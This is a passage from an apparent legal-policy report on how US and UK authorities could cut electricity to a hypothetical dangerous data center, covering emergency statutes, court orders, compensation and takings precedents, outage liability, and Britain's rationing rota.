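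A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against Marlow Electric if a federal judge had already ordered the Ridge Road data center to stop operating and it had ignored the order. But the burden on Marlow Electric would be heavier, because it would have to cut off service and lose a large customer, while the telephone company had to help monitor a service that stayed on. Marlow Electric could also cite its duty to serve as a reason to resist. The government might not need the utility's help if US marshals could open the site's own main switch.

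The Act also can't create the first order. In 1985 the Supreme Court called it "a residual source of authority" for matters that no statute covers, as quoted in *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case*, HackerNoon's copy of a 2016 government filing. In the San Bernardino case, a judge ordered Apple to help unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple objected, and the government dropped its request after finding another way in, so no higher court decided how far the Act reaches.

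### Governors and mayors

Under California's Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when people and property face extreme peril on a scale that a single city or county probably can't handle. The governor can then issue orders with the force of law and exercise the state's full police power, its general authority to protect health and safety, in the affected area. Willfully disobeying a lawful order is a misdemeanor. The Act has no clause on disconnecting a customer, but the powers it grants are broad enough to support an order to do so. It would be harder to show that a danger at one address was beyond local control.

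The Texas Disaster Act covers an imminent threat of widespread or severe harm from any natural or man-made cause. The governor can control who occupies premises in a disaster area and can commandeer private property, subject to compensation. Read literally, these powers would let state officials take over Marlow Electric's breakers and open them. The Act also lets the governor restrict sales of alcohol, explosives and combustibles, but Ridge Road's lawyers would point out that this list doesn't include electricity.

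Mayors have similar powers on a smaller scale. A Texas mayor's disaster declaration lasts seven days unless the city council extends it. In California, cities can issue orders to protect life and property during a local emergency, but the state constitution prevents them from regulating matters that the legislature has given to the CPUC. A mayor whose city gets its power from PG&E would therefore have trouble ordering the company to disconnect a customer.

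### Los Angeles in 2020

Los Angeles owns its electric and water utility, the Department of Water and Power. During the coronavirus pandemic, the city prohibited most gatherings, but large parties continued at rented houses. On August 7, 2020, Mayor Eric Garcetti issued an order under the city charter and administrative code that made violations a misdemeanor and provided for utility shutoffs (City of Los Angeles, 2020). After a written warning, the deputy mayor for public safety could ask the Department in writing to cut off a property, which the Department was then "authorized" to do. The order didn't provide for a hearing or set a date for restoring service.

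The mayor's office gave this account of the first shutoff, according to Michigan Public's *Los Angeles Mayor Shuts Off Power At Hollywood Hills House* (2020):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | Garcetti announces that the city may cut off party houses |
| August 8 | Police find a large party at a house in the Hollywood Hills and post a warning |
| August 14 | The house holds another party, and police post a final notice |
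| August 19 | Garcetti authorizes the shutoff, and the house loses service |

A second house went through the process faster. Police posted warnings on August 24, there was another large gathering on August 30, and Garcetti authorized a shutoff on September 1, according to *LA mayor shuts off utilities to homes holding parties during pandemic*.

Oliver Dunford, a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against government overreach, argued that the city had violated due process by giving customers notice but no hearing. Dunford (2020), in *Hey L.A. Mayor Garcetti, you can’t turn off people’s utilities*, pointed out that someone who didn't pay for water got 60 days and a chance to challenge the bill, while the hosts got neither.

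The city could reply that it had to act quickly because a deadly virus was spreading. That would justify sending police to end a party, but it is a weaker reason for skipping a hearing before the shutoff at the first house, which came 11 days after the first warning and long after the party had ended. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

Nearby Santa Monica adopted a similar rule that month that covered only water, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica Explicitly Prohibits Large Gatherings and Extends Local Emergency* (2020). The city runs its own water system but gets its electricity from Southern California Edison.

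Los Angeles already had a permanent shutoff rule for unlicensed cannabis shops. The City of Los Angeles' draft, *An ordinance amending Section 104.15 of Article 4, Chapter X* (2019), let the Department disconnect a site once the police or another city department confirmed in writing that there were commercial cannabis sales or production there. According to Dunford, the city's cannabis regulator also had to confirm that the business had no license. The Los Angeles Department of Cannabis Regulation publishes a list of addresses that have lost service. A shop's license status is easy to check, which leaves less for a hearing to decide, though an owner could still dispute what was happening inside.

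### From a hazard to an open switch

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a fire inspector finds batteries overheating at Ridge Road, and the managers refuse to shut anything down. These are rough times for getting the power off:

| Route | What has to happen | Power off |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | The inspector calls Marlow Electric, and its engineer agrees that there is a hazard | 10 a.m. |
| Governor's order | The governor's lawyers draft a declaration and an order, and the company obeys | Mid-afternoon |
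| Temporary restraining order | The inspector signs a sworn statement, the city attorney files it, a judge signs the order and someone serves it | 5 p.m. |
| Shutoff on the Los Angeles model, if the city owned the utility | Officials post a warning, find a second violation and send a written request | One to two weeks later |
| All Writs Act | A federal judge orders the site to stop, then orders the utility to help | The same day at best; three weeks if the utility fights as the telephone company did |
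| Nuisance suit with no emergency order | Both sides present evidence | Weeks or months later |

The tariff is the fastest route only because overheating batteries are an electrical hazard. If the inspector had worried about the software instead, Marlow Electric's engineer would have found sound wiring and left the power on.

The city attorney would then go to court, but the evidence might be too weak if its only source is an anonymous call from someone who claims to work at Ridge Road. In the New York case, the judge had a sworn statement that identified the address, the two telephones and the suspected crime. A judge asked to shut down a business will want a comparable statement from an employee or an expert who has seen what the computers are doing.

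A well-supported order can still fail if it names the wrong company. Under Rule 65, an injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. If the order names only the company that runs Ridge Road, Marlow Electric can argue that supplying a customer under a tariff isn't acting together with it. An order that names only Marlow Electric fails if a transmission company owns the breakers. The city attorney should find out who owns each switch before filing and ask for an order against every owner.

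An order to the utility alone would also let Ridge Road keep running on its backup generators. Marlow Electric has no right to enter and turn them off, so the judge would need to order the data center's operator to shut them down and keep them off. The judge would also need to authorize officers to enter and shut them down if the operator refuses.

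## Who pays: compensation, takings and liability

An emergency order can impose costs on the utility that obeys it, the customers who lose power, and other people harmed by the outage. Utilities can often pass their costs on to other customers. A business that loses power usually bears its own losses, and people hurt in an outage rarely win damages unless the utility was grossly negligent. The government seldom pays unless a court finds that it took private property.

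### The utility's cost of obeying

Section 202(c) provides no federal money. According to the U.S. Code, the companies affected by an order first try to agree on terms among themselves. If they fail, the Secretary of Energy can hold a hearing, before or after the order takes effect, and set terms that include "the compensation or reimbursement which should be paid to or by any such party". For plants kept open past retirement, the Department of Energy has left FERC to set the rates, so customers pay the cost through their electricity bills.

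The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan is the largest example. In August 2025 FERC approved a way to spread the plant's costs across much of MISO's region, reasoning that the Department had ordered it to run for the region's benefit. Consumers Energy, the main owner, is therefore seeking payment from customers in Michigan and 10 other states, according to Grist. In January it filed a claim covering only the first order, from May 2025, for what the plant's three owners had actually spent minus the plant's earnings in MISO's markets (Consumers Energy, 2026). The claim came to about $42 million, according to Latitude Media's *In Michigan, Trump’s coal plant orders have a $42 million price tag*.

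Later orders cost much more. The Vanguard USA reported that Consumers Energy put the net cost through June 30, 2026, at $259 million after $239 million in MISO revenues, so the plant earned back a little less than half of what it cost. The net cost averaged about $640,000 a day over 13 months, which fits the environmental groups' estimate of more than $600,000 reported by CBS News. By late October the utility's figure was above $300 million, according to Martucci (2026), in *CMS Energy CEO predicts data center ‘progress’ after midterms*.

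At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May 2026, the utility's lawyer gave a much lower figure, saying the orders had cost $43 million so far, according to Lavelle in *Trump admin defends its coal must-run orders in court*. That figure probably covers only the first order, because it is so close to the January claim.

The court then vacated that first order, which raises the question of whether customers can get refunds. FERC had refused to wait for the litigation to end before deciding how to share the costs. According to Utility Dive, it said parties could still challenge whether the spending was prudent and could request rehearing to preserve an argument for refunds. Customers can now argue that an unlawful order cannot justify a charge. Consumers Energy can reply that it had to obey the order while it was in force and could have faced penalties of more than $1 million a day for disobeying. Benesch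 describes the cost-recovery questions as unresolved. If FERC orders refunds, the utility would have a strong incentive to seek the money from the federal government.

The owners of Craig Unit 1, a coal unit in Colorado, had no such regional arrangement. The unit had broken down 11 days before the order arrived, so the owners had to repair a unit they were about to close. A study for the Sierra Club estimated that running it would cost about $85 million a year. Duane Highley, who runs the cooperative that operates the plant, said there was "not a clear path" to sharing costs with others in the region, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Trump administration orders aging Colorado coal plant to stay open* (2026). The cooperative's members bear any loss because it has no outside shareholders to absorb it.

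Two of the Colorado coal plant's owners asked the Department to reconsider, arguing that it had failed to ensure compensation (Co-op News, *Colorado electric co-ops challenge federal government over coal plant*). They also claimed that the order violated their constitutional property rights (Colorado Public Radio, *Colorado power providers challenge Trump order blocking coal plant closure*, 2026). By May, they and the state had gone to court (Llanes, *Utilities planned to shut down a Colorado coal-fired power plant*, 2026). In Indiana, CenterPoint Energy took its costs for the Culley plant to both FERC and the state commission (Indiana Public Media, *Michigan wins coal plant case, but Indiana's plants still remain open*, 2026).

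These disputes are about orders to run. An order to disconnect a customer costs the utility much less. If Marlow Electric cuts off the Ridge Road data center's 60 megawatts for ten days, it sells 14,400 fewer megawatt-hours. At $70 each, it loses about $1 million in sales but offsets part of that by buying less power. It would normally ask state regulators to let it recover the rest through its rates.

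Ridge Road might try to recover its own losses through FERC under section 215A, as a "user" of critical infrastructure. But the statute covers only costs incurred "to comply", and lost business does not easily fit that wording.

A data center has a better claim to compensation if a 202(c) order makes it run its backup generators, because it is then supplying relief to the grid under the order. The Secretary could plausibly require the grid operator to reimburse it. A 300-megawatt site burning 21,000 gallons of diesel an hour would spend $84,000 an hour on fuel at $4 a gallon.

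### Taking property and stopping a business

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to states and cities. To be compensated under this rule, a customer who loses power must show that the government took property, which is harder than showing that it caused a loss.

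In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), a First World War requisition at Niagara Falls had cut off a paper mill's canal water. The government argued that it had dealt only with the power company. The Supreme Court ordered it to compensate the mill's owner anyway, because the right to use that water was the owner's property under New York law and the government had diverted all of it.

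In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate at well below the market price. The government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918 and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia recovered nothing for the lost bargain. The Court wrote that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things." The government had appropriated the steel, which did not yet belong to Omnia, but had only frustrated the contract by making it impossible to perform.

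The Ridge Road data center is in Omnia's position if it only buys electricity from Marlow Electric. An order to stop deliveries frustrates its contract with the utility but takes nothing the data center owns. If the data center had bought a share of a nearby power plant, and the government diverted that share to an army base, the data center could rely on *International Paper*.

The government may owe compensation for taking control of a business even if it doesn't take ownership. In May 1943 the federal government took over most of the nation's coal mines to prevent a strike, and it held Pewee Coal's mine for more than five months. The managers stayed on, but they worked as the government's agents and flew its flag. The government later argued that the takeover had been a formality. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government had to pay for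 operating losses it had caused. The award was $2,241.26 because the company could recover only the losses traced to a wage increase made during government control.

Craig's owners might compare themselves to Pewee, since both had to operate at a loss for a public purpose. But the Department of Energy never took possession of Craig and left its owners in charge. A regulated company can also claim a taking if its rates are too low to give it a fair return, and that claim may fit the Craig owners' situation better.

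Even when the government destroys property, it does not always have to pay the owner. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army blew up several companies' oil terminals to keep them out of enemy hands. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled for the government. It compared the demolition to pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading through a city, which officials had long been allowed to do without compensation. A grid operator who cuts off a data center seconds before a regional blackout could make the same argument, but it would be weaker for an official who had a week to plan.

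The case closest to a shutdown order is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The order lasted until June 1945. Several owners sued for their losses, but the Supreme Court held there had been no taking. The government had ordered the owners to stop mining but had not occupied the mines or used their equipment, and the Court was unwilling to treat temporary wartime restrictions on business as takings. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the order left the owners no better off than a seizure would have.

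As Harlan argued, a gold miner loses the same income whether soldiers occupy the mine or an official forbids digging. But the majority's rule is easier for courts to apply, and it lets the government restrict many businesses in a crisis without paying each one. It also gives officials a reason to prefer a closure order to a takeover, even when a takeover would do less damage.

### The Penn Central test

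A regulation can still be a taking if it goes too far, even though the government neither occupies nor uses the property. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the owner of Grand Central Terminal sued because the city would not let it build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court ruled for the city 6–3 and named three things that courts should weigh:

- the economic effect on the owner
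- how far the regulation interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations"
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a physical invasion or adjusts burdens and benefits for the common good

Suppose Ridge Road is worth $1 billion and loses $50 million in a shutdown. That is 5 percent of its value, and owners with much larger losses have failed to win takings claims. Its tariff probably warns that service may stop in an emergency, so it could hardly have expected uninterrupted power. The third factor depends on the reason for the order. A state that closes a site to prevent serious harm has a much better defense than one that closes it to give its electricity to somebody else.

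The length of a restriction also affects whether it is a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as an automatic taking. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court relied on that decision in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), when it rejected a takings claim against the governor's closure of businesses during the coronavirus pandemic. A ten-day shutdown would be hard to distinguish from the pandemic closures unless the government had singled out one company on weak evidence.

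Courts have traditionally required a takings claimant to show that the official had authority to act, which could leave the victim of an unauthorized shutdown worse off than the victim of a lawful one. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most takings cases against the federal government, softened this rule in *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024). It let landlords pursue a takings claim over the federal pandemic ban on evictions, although the Supreme Court had concluded that the agency probably lacked the power to impose the ban. The Federal Circuit allowed the claim because the agency had acted within its general duties and Congress had not expressly forbidden the ban. The Department of Energy's orders to keep plants open may meet the same conditions, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling would not necessarily defeat an owner's takings claim.

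### Damages for harm from the outage

Most utilities' tariffs limit what customers can recover for an interruption. Regulators accept these limits because a single blackout could otherwise bankrupt the utility, and customers would pay for that risk through their rates. Under a common rule, the utility is liable for gross negligence but not for ordinary negligence.

A utility can be liable for failing to disconnect customers as well as for disconnecting them. In the New York City blackout of July 1977, lightning disabled several transmission lines, and Consolidated Edison's control room did not disconnect customers in time to save the rest of the system. In *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), New York's highest court upheld a jury's finding of gross negligence and an award of about $40,000 to a grocery chain for spoiled food and lost business.

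Four years later, in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.*, the same court rejected a claim by a 77-year-old tenant who had fallen on a dark basement staircase during that blackout. His landlord bought the electricity for the stairs, and the court held that Consolidated Edison owed the tenant no duty there. It worried that recognizing a duty would make the company liable to millions of people.

#### The federal shields

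The U.S. Code protects companies that obey a 202(c) order only from liability for violating environmental law. Summaries often suggest broader protection; National Law Review, for example, describes it as covering any action taken to comply, even if a court later sets the order aside. A coal plant that exceeds its pollution limits under an order is safe from environmental penalties and citizen suits, even if the order is later set aside. A utility that cuts off a customer has no express protection from the customer's claim for damages.

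Section 215A has no provision on lawsuits over lost business either. Marlow Electric would have to argue that a state court cannot make it pay for doing what federal law required. That argument is good while the order stands but less certain if a court later finds the order unlawful.

The Defense Production Act and IEEPA protect companies much better, because they also cover claims for damages. The Defense Production Act does so even if the order proves invalid. If the government can choose between statutes, the utility's lawyers should ask it to use one of these two.

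#### Suits over the California shutoffs

Anthony Gantner, a PG&E customer, sought $2.5 billion for people who lost power in the wildfire shutoffs of late 2019. He argued that PG&E's years of neglecting its grid had made the shutoffs necessary, not that the company should have left the lines on.

The California Supreme Court rejected the suit in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp.* (2023). A state law prevents courts from interfering with the utility commission's work, and the commission had issued detailed rules on when utilities may shut off power. The court reasoned that a company facing damages for every shutoff might leave a dangerous line on, which would upset the balance the commission was trying to strike. The court did not decide whether PG&E's tariff also barred the claim.

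The ruling leaves customers dependent on the commission, which can fine a utility or order bill credits but does not award damages for losses such as spoiled medicine or a week of lost business. The ruling would help Marlow Electric less if the company cut off a single customer for a reason that no commission rule covered, because a lawsuit would then interfere much less with the commission's regulation.

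#### Suits over the Texas outages

In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held 5–4 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, the government's protection from lawsuits it has not consented to. ERCOT is a private nonprofit corporation, but the majority considered it an arm of the state because the Public Utility Commission controls its budget, rules and operations. The dissenting justices would have denied that protection to a private organization. The ruling covered two cases, one about payments after the February 2021 storm and the other about forecasts that had encouraged a company to build power plants. The immunity also blocks damages claims by people who lost power.

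Grid operators elsewhere cannot count on the Texas ruling. MISO and PJM rely on federally approved tariffs, which generally leave them liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

Thousands of Texans also sued the utilities that had carried out ERCOT's instructions. They alleged that companies including Oncor and CenterPoint had failed to rotate the outages and had cut off gas facilities that supplied power plants. The utilities' tariff excused ordinary negligence, so the plaintiffs alleged gross negligence and intentional nuisance.

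In June 2025, the Texas Supreme Court dismissed the nuisance claims for good in *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co.* It also found the gross negligence allegations inadequate but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. To succeed, they must show that a utility knew of an extreme risk and went ahead with conscious indifference to people's safety. That will be difficult where the utility was following an instruction meant to prevent a statewide collapse. It may be easier where staff could have rotated an outage but knowingly left the same homes in the cold for days.

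Suing the federal government over a harmful shutdown order would be difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve judgment about public policy. An emergency shutdown order would almost certainly fall within that exclusion.

### Ten days without power at Ridge Road

Suppose Ridge Road loses $5 million for each day its computers are off. Its backup generators can run only the cooling system, so a ten-day shutdown costs it $50 million. It could lose the same amount under three quite different orders:

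| Order | What Marlow Electric could recover | What Ridge Road could recover |
|---|---|---|
| During an attack on the grid, the Secretary uses section 215A to have Ridge Road disconnected | Substantial, prudent costs through FERC, if it cannot recover them otherwise | Probably nothing |
| The governor closes the site because its computers are dangerous | Its net lost sales, if state regulators allow it | Probably nothing if the order is lawful |
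| The governor takes over Ridge Road's own substation to supply a town whose substation has burned down | Little, because it sells the power to the town instead | Payment for the use of the substation; lost profits are disputed |

Under the Secretary's order, the data center could still sue Marlow Electric for gross negligence, for instance if the utility forgot to reconnect the site after the Secretary released it from the order. A takings claim would have to overcome the precedents in *Omnia*, *Central Eureka* and probably *Caltex*. Ridge Road's best chance would be to show that the Secretary cut it off for a reason unrelated to the attack.

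The governor's closure order is more open to dispute. The state would argue that nobody has a property right to run something dangerous and that it need not pay compensation for preventing a public nuisance. That defense weakens if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Ridge Road could then bring a takings claim and might sue the officials personally, though they would be immune unless they had violated clearly established rights. It could also sue Marlow Electric for cutting off service without a valid reason. The company would rely on any clause in its tariff that lets it disconnect a customer at a public authority's request, so its lawyers should check that the clause covers requests from the governor before the company opens the breakers.

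In the third case, the government has physically taken Ridge Road's equipment, so it has to pay. The usual measure is the property's rental value. If the substation is worth $20 million and would rent for a tenth of its value each year, ten days' rent would be about $55,000, a tiny fraction of what the data center lost.

Ridge Road would ask for more and cite *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, and its customers had to go elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the owner for any lasting loss in the value of that customer base as well as for the use of the plant. But the Army took and ran the whole business, whereas the governor wants only a substation. The state would argue that the data center's lost profits are a side effect of the taking, and that the Constitution does not normally require compensation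 for such losses. A state law on commandeered property may be more generous, so Ridge Road's lawyers should read it first.

Insurance could cover some of these losses, but many business interruption policies pay only after physical damage and exclude government seizures. Ridge Road may also owe refunds to its customers, unless its contracts excuse it when a public authority orders a shutdown.

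## Emergency electricity powers in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the grid operator can disconnect customers to protect the grid, and a government minister can order rationing when electricity is short. Ministers can also make emergency regulations against almost any serious danger, and could use them to cut off a customer even when there is plenty of electricity. Great Britain does not divide authority over electricity the way the United States does between federal and state governments, so one minister can command every network company.

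### Cuts by the grid operator

The government-owned National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances Great Britain's grid. Regional network companies own the local wires and must follow NESO's instructions under the Grid Code, the technical rules for using the transmission system. NESO doesn't need a minister's permission to tell these companies to reduce demand when there is too little generation or a problem on the transmission system, such as an overloaded line.

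*The Serviced Grid Code* (2023), issued by NESO's predecessor, National Grid ESO, gave a network company two minutes to start disconnecting customers and five minutes to finish, for cuts of up to 20 percent of its demand. By comparison, Entergy took 13 minutes to start disconnecting customers in New Orleans in 2025. Britain's grid operator may also itself disconnect sites that take power directly from the transmission system, whereas US grid operators usually work through a utility.

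These fast cuts hit the same groups of customers each time, because the network companies choose the groups in advance. Ofgem (2026), the energy regulator, approved a fairer method called the Demand Control Rotation Protocol, which took effect on August 13, 2026. NESO can use it when it has at least eight hours' warning of a shortage. The protocol divides 90 percent of each company's demand into 18 blocks of about 5 percent each and leaves the other 10 percent for protected sites. NESO can rotate outages of about three hours among 14 blocks and keeps the other four for sudden emergencies.

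Unlike US standards, the British protocol does not yet include measures to keep manual cuts away from feeders with automatic underfrequency relays, and Ofgem has left that problem for a later review. The protocol also excludes sites connected directly to the transmission system, according to NESO's *Final Modification Report GC0176* (2026), although NESO can still use its older powers on them.

All of these powers are for solving problems on the grid. Like MISO in the United States, NESO has no authority to disconnect a data center because of what its computers are doing.

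### The rationing plan and the laws behind it

The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) is a plan for rationing electricity during a shortage that could last days or weeks. Northern Ireland has its own version, NIE Networks' *Electricity Supply Emergency Code Northern Ireland (ESEC)*. The British plan is not a law, so the energy minister has to put it into effect under one of two statutes.

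Section 96 of the *Electricity Act 1989* lets the minister direct electricity companies in an emergency that may disrupt supplies. The *Energy Act 1976* gives the minister wider powers, but most of them require an Order in Council, a formal order that the King makes on ministers' advice. The usual ground for such an order is "an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies". An order made on that ground lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after 12 months unless they extend it.

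While an Order in Council is in force, the minister can forbid a company to supply electricity to specified customers, a power that section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act does not explicitly provide. The minister can also forbid a business to use electricity for specified purposes or at specified times. The same powers apply to fuel, so the minister could stop a data center from burning diesel in its backup generators. Disobeying one of these directions without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

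### How the rota works

The rationing plan uses the same 18 blocks as NESO's protocol, lettered A to U without F, I and O. Customers can find their letter on their electricity bills. At level 1, one block is off at a time. Each further level adds another block, and at level 18 every block is off.

If the shortage affects only the morning and evening peaks, NESO goes through the blocks in alphabetical order and starts the next emergency where it left off. If cuts have to continue day and night, it uses a fixed weekly timetable. The level can change daily:

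1. By 2 p.m., NESO advises the energy department on the cuts needed for the next day.
2. By 3 p.m., the department confirms a plan, which NESO then tries to reduce.
3. By 5:30 p.m., NESO sends the network companies their detailed schedules.
4. The new schedule starts at 12:30 a.m.

#### A week at level 9

At level 9, half the blocks are off at any time. A household in block A would have these outages under the weekly timetable:

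| Day | Power off | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12:30–3:30 a.m., 6:30–9:30 a.m., 12:30–3:30 p.m., 6:30 p.m.–12:30 a.m. | 15 |
| Tuesday | 12:30–3:30 a.m., 9:30 a.m.–12:30 p.m., 3:30 p.m.–12:30 a.m. | 15 |
| Wednesday | 3:30–6:30 a.m., 9:30 a.m.–12:30 p.m., 3:30–9:30 p.m. | 12 |
| Thursday | 12:30–3:30 a.m., 6:30–9:30 a.m., 12:30–3:30 p.m., 6:30 p.m.–12:30 a.m. | 15 |
| Friday | 6:30–9:30 a.m., 12:30–6:30 p.m., 9:30 p.m.–12:30 a.m. | 12 |
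| Saturday | 3:30–6:30 a.m., 9:30 a.m.–12:30 p.m., 3:30–6:30 p.m. | 9 |
| Sunday | 12:30–3:30 a.m., 9:30 a.m.–12:30 p.m., 3:30–9:30 p.m. | 12 |

The household has no power for 90 of the week's 168 hours. Some outages are consecutive, so one lasts from 6:30 p.m. on Monday until 3:30 a.m. on Tuesday. At level 4 the same household would be without power for 36 hours, 27 of them from Monday to Wednesday, because the timetable concentrates each block's outages on three days where possible.

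A plastics factory in the same block that works from 6:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. on weekdays loses 33 of its 60 working hours at level 9. The remaining 27 hours come in nine separate three-hour periods, which are of little use for a process that takes half a day to warm up.

### Protected sites

The plan exempts four groups of sites from the rota:

- Tier 0: essential energy sites, such as power stations and gas compressor stations
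- Tier 1: major hospitals, such as those with emergency departments and intensive care units
- Tier 2: other vital services, including waterworks, major airports, emergency control rooms and data centers that essential services depend on
- Tier 3: industries that run continuously and use a lot of energy, such as glass and steel

A site has to apply to its network company. Applicants in Tiers 1 and 2 need a letter of support from the responsible government department. Those in Tier 3 need an independent assessment of the damage outages would cause. They must show that repeated outages would cost at least 10 percent of the value of the site's fixed assets, or that the site would need more than 12 hours to restart.

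The site normally has to show that it can't install backup generators or can't provide its essential service with them alone. It also needs its own feeder, or one shared with so few other customers that keeping it on wastes little power. Many data centers have full backup, so they would have trouble qualifying even if their work is essential. They would stay in the rota and switch to their generators during each outage.

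Protection from rota disconnections applies to sites and does not cover people at home. National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* warns that the rota includes even households on the Priority Services Register, a list of customers who may need extra help. People who rely on medical equipment at home therefore need a plan for power cuts.

Protected sites still have to reduce their electricity use as far as they reasonably can. A Tier 3 glassworks could keep its furnace hot enough to avoid damage, but might not be able to make glass.

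### Orders to large users

The minister can also order businesses to use less electricity while leaving the power on. With an Order in Council in force, for example, the minister could require them to cut their consumption by a set percentage. The minister could also require suppliers to identify the large users so that officials can check compliance. If the cut were 40 percent, the plastics factory could run normally for three days a week and close for two, which would disrupt it much less than the rota.

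To conserve energy, the minister can restrict electricity use without an Order in Council, after consulting the organizations that represent those affected. The restriction can apply to a single named site. But a minister who used this power on a data center because its software was dangerous would risk losing in court, since judges can set aside a decision made for a purpose outside the statute.

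### The three-day week

Britain restricted businesses' use of electricity in the winter of 1973–74. The price of oil had soared, and coal miners had been refusing to work overtime since November, so power stations were using up their coal. On December 13, 1973, Prime Minister Edward Heath announced that most businesses would soon be able to use electricity on only three specified days a week, and couldn't work longer on those days to make up the time. Plants that ran continuously could instead use about 65 percent of their normal electricity. The rules, which took full effect at the start of January, exempted essential services such as hospitals and food shops.

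The main legal basis appears to have been the Fuel and Electricity (Control) Act 1973, which Parliament passed that December. The government had also declared a state of emergency in November under the Emergency Powers Act 1920. Parliament later repealed the 1973 Act's main powers and put similar ones in the Energy Act 1976.

The three-day week relied on businesses to obey, as Harry Garfield's factory closures in the United States had in 1918, and did not require anyone to disconnect their supply. It also began before the power stations ran out of coal. Heath lost office after an election in February 1974. The new government settled with the miners, and the restrictions ended in early March.

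### Does section 96 require a threat to electricity?

A minister can act under section 96 without involving the King or Parliament, so it is quicker to use than the Energy Act. The minister's direction must help deal with a "civil emergency" or protect the security of sites that generate, transmit or supply electricity.

Section 96 covers a civil emergency only if, in the minister's opinion, it "is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies". The emergency can have any cause, so section 96, unlike section 215A of the US Federal Power Act, would cover a faulty software update that crashed the grid's control rooms.

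If a data center's computers were being used to attack hospitals but the electricity supply was in no danger, there would be no civil emergency under section 96. If the attack also threatened the grid, the minister could act to mitigate "the effects" of the emergency, which the section does not limit to effects on electricity. The minister might then lawfully give a direction to cut off the data center to protect the hospitals as well as the grid.

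The power to protect electricity sites doesn't require an emergency. It could justify cutting off electricity to a building from which someone was trying to hack into a power station's control system.

Section 96 applies to companies that have an electricity license or an exemption that lets them generate or supply power without one. It does not cover ordinary customers. But a data center may need such an exemption to run its own generators, and in that case the minister could arguably order it to leave them off.

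The minister has to consult a company before giving it a direction. A direction overrides the company's other duties under the *Electricity Act 1989*, but the section doesn't mention the company's contracts. The Energy Act is safer for the company here because the minister can excuse it from contractual obligations while an Order in Council is in force.

Section 96 sets no time limit on directions. The minister must normally give Parliament a copy of each direction, but can keep it secret to protect national security or someone's commercial interests. The minister can also forbid the company to disclose it. A customer who lost power under a secret direction might not know whom to sue.

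### The Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is much broader. It defines an emergency as one of these:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in at least one region of the UK
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security

A threat to human welfare can involve loss of life, illness, damage to property, or disruption of communications, transport, energy or other essential supplies, so it does not have to involve electricity.

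The King can make emergency regulations by Order in Council. If waiting for an Order might cause serious damage, a senior minister can make the regulations alone. An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and there must be an urgent need for new regulations to deal with it. Each regulation must be appropriate and proportionate to the part of the emergency it addresses. Regulations are hard to justify if existing law would work in time.

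The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can. They can prohibit activities, override other laws and let ministers give orders by word of mouth. They can also let officials requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". But they can't ban strikes, require military service or set a prison sentence longer than three months.

Like the Fifth Amendment in the United States, the European Convention on Human Rights protects property. British regulations must respect the Convention, and a permanent seizure without payment would normally violate it. A temporary shutdown would be easier to defend, because courts tend to treat it as a control on how the owner uses the property.

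A minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. The two Houses can also amend or cancel them. If Parliament is away, it generally has to return within five days. Approved regulations still lapse after 30 days, although the government can make new ones. Courts can strike down regulations that violate Convention rights.

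No government appears to have used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. During the coronavirus pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament instead. Governments declared 12 states of emergency under the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which the 2004 Act replaced.

### What the United States lacks

Suppose the Ridge Road data center is in Britain, electricity is plentiful, and ministers have good evidence that someone is using the center's computers to prepare the release of a deadly virus. The Grid Code, the Energy Act and section 96 would not help, because nothing threatens the energy supply. But the release would threaten loss of life, so this could be an emergency under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. A minister could make regulations ordering the network company to open its breakers and the data center's operator to leave the generators off. The regulations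 could also let police enter the building to make sure.

No US federal statute covers this case as clearly. If there is no danger to the grid and no foreign threat, a President might have to rely on the Constitution alone. A state governor may have broader emergency powers, but only within that state.

British ministers would still have to show that they needed the regulations. A court might find the regulations unnecessary if the police could use a search warrant to stop the computers in time. An express ministerial power to shut data centers, which has been proposed, would avoid some of the dispute over necessity. Under either approach, a minister who merely suspects that the computers might become dangerous one day would struggle to show that the need is urgent.

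## Emergency electricity powers in the European Union, Germany and France

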